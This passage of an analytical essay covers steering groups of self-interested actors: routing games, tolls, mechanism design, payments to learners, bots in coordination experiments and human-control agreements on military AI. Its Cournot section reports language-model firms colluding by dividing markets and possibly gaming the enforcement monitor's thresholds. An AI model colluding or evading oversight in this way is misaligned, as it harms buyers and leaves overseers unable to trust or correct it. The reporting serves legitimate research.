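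The ranking is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than it looks. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030, and a process that takes decades would not show up by then. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found it harder to picture gradual social change than an attack. The list also ranks causes separately from their effects. One participant suspected that interactions among millions of AI agents could be a main cause of lost human agency, and another saw multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks. Since the participants volunteered and specialise in AI risk, they may also be more worried than other experts.

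MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's own summary, suggests that competition and the replacement of human labour may be hard to address through safeguards on AI models alone. This agrees with the third and fourth premises, but it is the team's interpretation, and the experts did not rate the premises.

### Losing the means or losing the goals

Gradual disempowerment could damage both parts of control, setting goals and achieving them. In the economy, people would mainly lose the means to achieve their goals. A driver whom the delivery company has replaced still wants a house, but has no wage to pay for it and no work to withhold. Similarly, citizens of a largely automated state might choose a goal in a proper vote but have no way to make officials, companies or machines pursue it.

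AI systems could also shape people's goals through culture if they supply most of people's news, entertainment and companionship. This would not necessarily be a loss of control, since people have always learned their goals from those around them. Chin and colleagues' requirement that an entity be able to *reset* its goals is a better test. People who could still compare their way of life with others, argue about it and change it would pass, even if AI had greatly influenced them.

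The definition has a gap because it measures control by the goals people actually choose. A population might reliably get food, medicine and entertainment but have given up trying to change the law. Under Chin and colleagues' formula, it is in control because it achieves every goal it sets. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a position to cattle that others feed and house. To decide which description fits, an observer would have to ask what the population could still achieve if it wanted something else.

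## Steering a system of many choosers

A population that wants a different outcome does not have to command everyone to get it. *Steering* means changing players' options, payoffs or information so that their own decisions lead to a desired outcome. How much of the system someone must direct depends on how everyone else responds.

### Directing some of the traffic

In Pigou's example, drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes an hour, and a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. Left alone, they all take the narrow road, although an even split would minimize the average journey time. If a planner sends a share α of the drivers, up to a half, along the wide road, the others still prefer the narrow one, and the average journey lasts α + (1 − α)² hours.

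| Share directed | Directed drivers (hours) | Other drivers (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| A half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Directing a quarter of the drivers achieves three quarters of the possible gain. But those drivers gain nothing and would save time by disobeying, so the planner needs either real authority over them or a rota under which drivers take turns. It must also choose their routes well. If it divided them evenly between the roads, the average travel time would fall only to 0.89 hours, because half of them would be on the road they would have taken anyway.

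Directing a small share of drivers can achieve more when congestion sets in suddenly. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, directing a tenth of the drivers cuts the average trip from an hour to 25 minutes, and directing 21% gives the lowest possible average, 17 minutes. A high price of anarchy therefore does not mean that a system is hard to steer.

In other cases a planner can direct many drivers without changing travel times. Suppose the narrow road takes an hour once three quarters of the drivers use it, and proportionally less with fewer. Left alone, a quarter of the drivers take the wide road. If the planner orders a quarter of the drivers onto it, the rest take the narrow road and every journey still takes an hour. The planner must direct more than a quarter of the drivers to reduce the average travel time, and 62.5% to minimize it. Sharma and Williamson (2009) study this threshold,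 the smallest share that improves on what drivers do by themselves, in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*.

Tim Roughgarden proved limits that hold for any number of parallel roads. If delays rise linearly with traffic, a planner who directs a share α of the traffic can keep the average journey within 4/(3 + α) times the best possible. Directing a quarter of the traffic gives a limit of 1.23 times, the same ratio as in the last example. The planner can keep the ratio within 1/α no matter how suddenly congestion sets in, so directing half the traffic is enough to stay within twice the best possible.

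No such guarantee holds for road networks in general. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer prove that if the planner directs any share of traffic short of all of it, some network makes the result arbitrarily bad, whatever the planner does. In their example, some drivers travel the whole of a main road made up of many stretches. Others take side roads, each of which lets them cut through one stretch of the main road and delay everyone on it. A planner who directs half of all traffic can stop only two thirds of the side-road drivers from cutting through. The rest add an average of 20 minutes to each stretch, so a main road with 120 stretches takes 40 hours to drive. The average trip across all drivers then takes at least about ten hours, when an average of 45 minutes was possible.

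Extra road capacity can make up for a lack of control over drivers. Bonifaci and colleagues give a strategy for directing a share α of the traffic. With this strategy, the total journey time is never more than the lowest possible total for 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. That multiple is 2 when no traffic is directed and 1.5 when three quarters of it is.

Self-driving cars could give a planner such a share. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) proves that directing them among human drivers lowers the price of anarchy when delays rise linearly with traffic. Making the cars considerate is not a reliable substitute for directing them. Hill and Brown (2024) note in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that drivers who try to help others can make congestion worse in some networks.

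### A toll instead of an order

A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time produces the lowest average travel time without telling anyone which road to take. Travel time plus the toll, counted in hours, is then x + 0.5 on the narrow road and 1 on the wide one. Drivers move to the wide road until the two are equal, at x = 0.5, and the average journey takes 0.75 hours. At that point, the toll equals the total delay that one more driver on the narrow road causes the others.

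The drivers gain only if they get the toll money back in some form. The wide road takes an hour, and the narrow one takes half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour to them, so without a refund each driver is exactly as well off as before.

The planner also has to know how much drivers value their time. If they value an hour at €20, the right toll is €10. A planner who thought they valued it at €10 would charge €5, and three quarters of the drivers would stay on the narrow road. The average trip would then take 0.8125 hours, the same as if the planner had directed a quarter of the drivers.

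### Rules for players whose preferences nobody knows

In *mechanism design*, someone who does not know what the players want chooses the rules. The designer decides what players may report or do, and which outcomes and payments follow. Zhu and Başar treat mechanism design as a special case of a leader-follower game, in which the leader moves first by fixing the rules.

Suppose the delivery company has one new truck and wants to send it to the depot that would benefit most. If it asked the managers how much the truck would help, they would all exaggerate. It could instead have them bid from their own budgets, give the truck to the highest bidder and charge the second-highest bid. A manager's bid then affects whether they win but not what they pay. Bidding too high risks paying more than the truck is worth to the depot, and bidding too low risks losing it at a good price. Each manager therefore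 does best by bidding exactly what the truck is worth to their depot, and the company learns which depot values it most.

Many decisions cannot use payments. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that choose one of at least three possible outcomes from voters' rankings, without using chance. Under any such rule, if voters may hold any ranking, either one voter always decides or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Ben misreported his when he voted for wages although he preferred the depot. The company therefore cannot solve the problem by finding a cleverer voting rule.

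The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't measure how often lying helps, and it doesn't apply when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a favorite option and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. If three directors want 10, 20 and 40 trucks and the rule picks the middle number, the director who wants 40 gains nothing by asking for 100, and the one who wants 10 can only move the result further from 10. A designer who knows that preferences are single-peaked can get honest answers without payments.

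Payments also have limits. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and either might value it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more, unless someone forces the two to take part or subsidises them. The buyer has a reason to understate the item's value and the seller has a reason to overstate it, so some worthwhile sales fail.

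Suppose a used truck is worth between nothing and €40,000 to the seller and to the buyer, with all values equally likely. Under the best rule without a subsidy, the truck is sold only if the buyer values it at least €10,000 more than the seller does. That loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain, because the lost sales are the least valuable ones. An outsider could make every worthwhile sale happen by paying the seller the buyer's value and charging the buyer the seller's value, since neither could then affect their own price. But the outsider would lose the difference on each sale, which equals the whole gain from that sale. Two AI labs bargaining over what one should pay the other to slow down would face a similar difficulty if neither knew what the delay would cost the other.

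### Paying players who are still learning

These results assume that players work out their best choice. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes the much weaker assumption that players have *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds each player's average payoff comes to match or exceed what any single fixed strategy would have earned them. A mediator watches them play and may pay them, but never fine them. It aims to bring them to a chosen equilibrium while its average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

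The joint sorting centre shows how this can be cheap. Suppose the mediator promises 2.1 to any company that invests alone, which would otherwise get nothing. If its rival invests, a company then earns 4 by investing and 3 by not investing. If its rival does not invest, it earns 2.1 by investing and 2 by not investing. Each company therefore does best by investing, whatever it expects the other to do, and when both invest, the mediator pays nothing.

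In the general scheme, the mediator pays a small bonus each round to every player who makes the intended move. If some other player has departed from the plan, it adds a larger payment equal to the whole range of possible payoffs. The intended move is then always the best one, and the large payments stop as players learn to make it.

The mediator must know every player's payoffs and a limit on the players' regret, and it must see what each player does. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, because the mediator uses that knowledge to set the payments. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on learning without knowledge of others' payoffs therefore does not apply.

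No fixed total budget is enough to steer the players indefinitely. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with players who stay in a bad equilibrium, leave it only in rounds when the mediator pays them enough, and return when the money runs out. The total budget must keep growing, but it can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. With typical learners, playing 16 times as many rounds halves the guaranteed upper limits on the average payment and on departures from the plan, while the limit on total spending grows eightfold.

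For two players whose total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, these guarantees require about ten million rounds to ensure that the players follow the plan 95% of the time and that the average payment is at most a tenth of the payoff range. The researchers did not try to make these numbers small, and they report experiments in which steering worked well in large games. Even so, the method looks better suited to trading software than to companies that decide once a year.

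Games with several moves are harder to steer when the mediator sees only what players did, not what they would have done in other situations. The mediator may then have to promise payments for moves at points the game rarely reaches. Each promise must therefore be large to influence players, and no fixed limit on the payment per round works for all games. If the target requires players to randomise, the mediator may also have to advise them on their moves, as a traffic light does.

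For steering to be cheap, the target must also be an equilibrium already. The method can move players from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but holding them at an outcome they would rather leave requires continued payments. In the prisoner's dilemma over drivers' hours, a company gains 2 by working its drivers longer while its rival does not, so a mediator would have to pay each company at least 2 every month, forever, to keep hours short.

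### Three bots among seventeen people

A few players can steer a group without paying anyone or knowing the solution. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and saw only their neighbours' choices. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour.

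Such a group can get stuck. A player whose neighbours already use all three colours cannot avoid a clash unless a neighbour changes colour, so the group can fail even when everyone is choosing sensibly. The two drivers can get stuck at the south depot in the same way. In both cases, someone has to make a move that looks wrong before the group can reach a better outcome.

In some networks, bots took three of the positions. According to the study's supplementary information, each bot picked a colour at random with a set probability, and otherwise chose the colour least common among its neighbours. The researchers set this probability, or noise, at 0%, 10% or 30%, and put the bots in central, peripheral or random positions.

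Central bots with 10% noise helped most. Northwestern University's *Bad bots do good* reports that groups with these bots solved the game within the time limit 85% of the time, compared with 67% for groups of people alone, and that their median time was 103 seconds instead of 232. Groups whose bots had no noise or 30% noise did not outperform groups of people alone. The best groups did as well as groups in which the researchers had fixed three positions to fit a known solution, although the bots knew only their neighbours' colours. ISPR's *Pushy AI bots nudge humans to change behavior* (2017) reports that telling people some players were bots made no difference.

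The bots did not push the group towards any particular colouring, unlike the committed minorities that overturned conventions. Everyone also wanted the same result, so the experiment shows how to free a stuck group but doesn't show how to reconcile people with different interests.

A later experiment came closer to that problem. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which contributing helped others at a cost to oneself. Bots intervened in people's choices of partner, again using only local knowledge. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, whereas it usually declines in such groups. Intervening in partner choice worked better than the other strategies the researchers tried, but it may also be easier to abuse, since whoever runs the bots influences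 who deals with whom.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Rules can also come with penalties. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced rules with instructions alone in a simulated Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines prices. Language models ran two firms that each made two products. The models saw past results but could not message each other. In earlier work, such firms had divided the market, each specialising in a different product.

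One group of firms had no rules against collusion. A second had a prohibition on it written in its prompt. For the third, the researchers published a set of rules and penalties before play began. A program without any language model checked the firms' outputs for signs of collusion, such as high concentration, specialisation and simultaneous changes. Another program then issued warnings, fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions from the market. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief from the penalties.

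The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, using three models alone and in mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing concentration and specialisation with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
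| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and with GPT-5 Mini the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The penalties are meant to make collusion unprofitable, which happens when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The two firms that earned 900 by competing and 1,012.50 by colluding each gained 112.50 from collusion. A fine of 35% of profit would be about 354, so the chance of paying it would have to be at least 32%. A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), generalises this into an approach to groups of AI agents. It proposes that designers look for an environment in which compliance is the agents' best response, instead of relying on what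 the agents have learned to value.

The experiment supports this only in part. Deterrence did not make penalties unnecessary, because 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one warning or penalty, and the firms were fined 427 times in all. The firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover. Some of the improvement may have come from this advice, and a fourth group with the same notices but no fines would show how much.

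The enforcement program looked for two of the same signs that the researchers used to grade collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping output low. Their profits fell by 16%, which suggests they competed harder, but fines account for part of the fall. The prices buyers paid would be better evidence of competition.

### Agreements between rivals

Rival states have nobody above them to impose fines. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should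 stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

Chin and colleagues describe arms races as prisoner's dilemmas and warn against the argument that a state must use AI in war because the other side might. They add that AI, unlike older weapons, helps decide what armies will do as well as expanding what they can do. A government that wants to keep control of its own forces therefore has a reason to keep people involved whatever its rival does, and to that extent both sides would keep an agreement to do so without outside enforcement. But a side may be tempted to break the agreement if it expects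 that waiting for human approval would make it lose to a faster rival.

Verifying human involvement would first require defining it. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. Approval can be a formality even without time pressure. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, in which an AI tool allegedly produced a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, some without opening the attachments. A useful agreement would have to specify how much time and information the person approving has, and whether they can refuse.

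Each side would then need evidence that a person still decides on the other side's strikes. Inspectors can count missiles, but a strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person decided on it, and a software update could remove that person's role overnight. Records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, like the log kept in the Cournot experiment, would help inspectors reconstruct decisions afterwards. But they would not reveal a second system that keeps no records, and they might expose military secrets.

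Inspection can sustain an agreement even if it misses some breaches. Suppose the states face the same payoffs as the companies that limited drivers' hours: 3 a year if both comply, 5 for one that cheats undetected, and 1 once the agreement collapses. With a discount factor of δ, complying is the better choice if the yearly chance of detection is at least (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is 0.9, the chance needs to be only about 11%. The calculation no longer applies if a single undetected breach could decide a war.

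False alarms could also end an agreement. If inspections wrongly report a breach in 5% of years, there is a 40% chance of at least one false report within ten years. An agreement that ended at the first report would probably not last, so the parties would need intermediate steps, such as a request for an explanation through the incident channel, before either side withdrew. The November statements, as reported, include no definition, no provision for inspections and no response to a breach. They might still help if each side mainly needs to hear that the other prefers restraint.

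### Who controls the planner

Every method so far gives one person or company more power over the others, and whoever holds that power has their own goals. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) shows that a selfish leader who commits to a route first can increase the total delay in traffic.

Suppose two navigation companies each direct half the drivers on Pigou's roads and care only about their own customers. If they choose at the same time, each sends a third of all traffic along the narrow road, and the average journey takes 46.7 minutes. If one commits first, it sends all its customers along the narrow road, and the other then sends half of its customers along the wide road.

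| | Leader's customers | Other customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose together | 46.7 min | 46.7 min | 46.7 min |
| Selfish leader | 45 min | 52.5 min | 48.75 min |
| Public-minded leader | 60 min | 30 min | 45 min |

The leader has the same power in the last two rows, so the difference between them comes entirely from its goal. A company would lose customers by acting as a public-minded leader, which is a reason to give the task to a public body or pay the company to do it.

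Publishing the rules makes abuse easier to detect. In the Cournot experiment, the enforcement program could impose only penalties that the researchers had announced in advance, and it recorded each one. Anyone could check whether it had followed the rules, but these checks would not prevent someone from writing rules that favour one firm. The chair who sets the order of votes poses the same problem, and no technical device removes it. People need a way to replace the planner that does not depend on the planner's help.

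### When players learn the rules

Players who understand how someone steers them can exploit it. For example, the learners who defeat a fixed budget take payments while they last and then return to their old habits. Real companies might also refuse to cooperate to attract a subsidy.

Fixed limits also encourage gaming. Under the enforced rules of the Cournot experiment, a firm seeking relief had to keep a standard index of market concentration at or below 0.65. With two firms, the index is the sum of their squared market shares, so one firm could hold 77% of a product's market and still meet the condition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game such thresholds, and propose testing the rules against agents that try to game them.

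A regulator could also check firms at random, or revise the limits when firms cluster just below them. But changing the rules too often makes compliance harder to learn, and firms may spend more effort on predicting the regulator than on serving customers. The objection is therefore a reason to treat steering as a control loop, in which the regulator observes how firms respond and adjusts, rather than to give it up.

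### Orders, prices and variety

Tighter alignment can leave players fewer ways to respond, as when the delivery company scripts its drivers' work. Chin and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's *control paradox*, in which gaining control in one place may mean giving it up in another. For example, a shepherd controls the flock without controlling every sheep. A manager who restricts skilled staff too closely may lose solutions they would have found.

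The colouring game offers some evidence for this. Bots helped the group when they departed from their rule at random 10% of the time, but not when they always followed it or departed from it more often. The right amount of freedom probably depends on the task, so a designer would have to find it by experiment.

Rules can also forbid useful responses. If one firm makes a product more cheaply than its rival, some specialisation saves resources. A regulator that punished all specialisation would make collusion harder but production more expensive. For this reason, the Cournot experiment compared firms with the competitive equilibrium instead of an equal split.

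How much variety is lost depends on the method of steering. On an ordinary day, ordering half the drivers onto Pigou's wide road produces the same traffic as charging a toll on the narrow one. If an accident makes the wide road take three hours, the half ordered onto it still go there, and the average journey for all drivers takes an hour and 45 minutes. Drivers who face only the toll can see the delay, so they all pay to use the narrow road and arrive within an hour.
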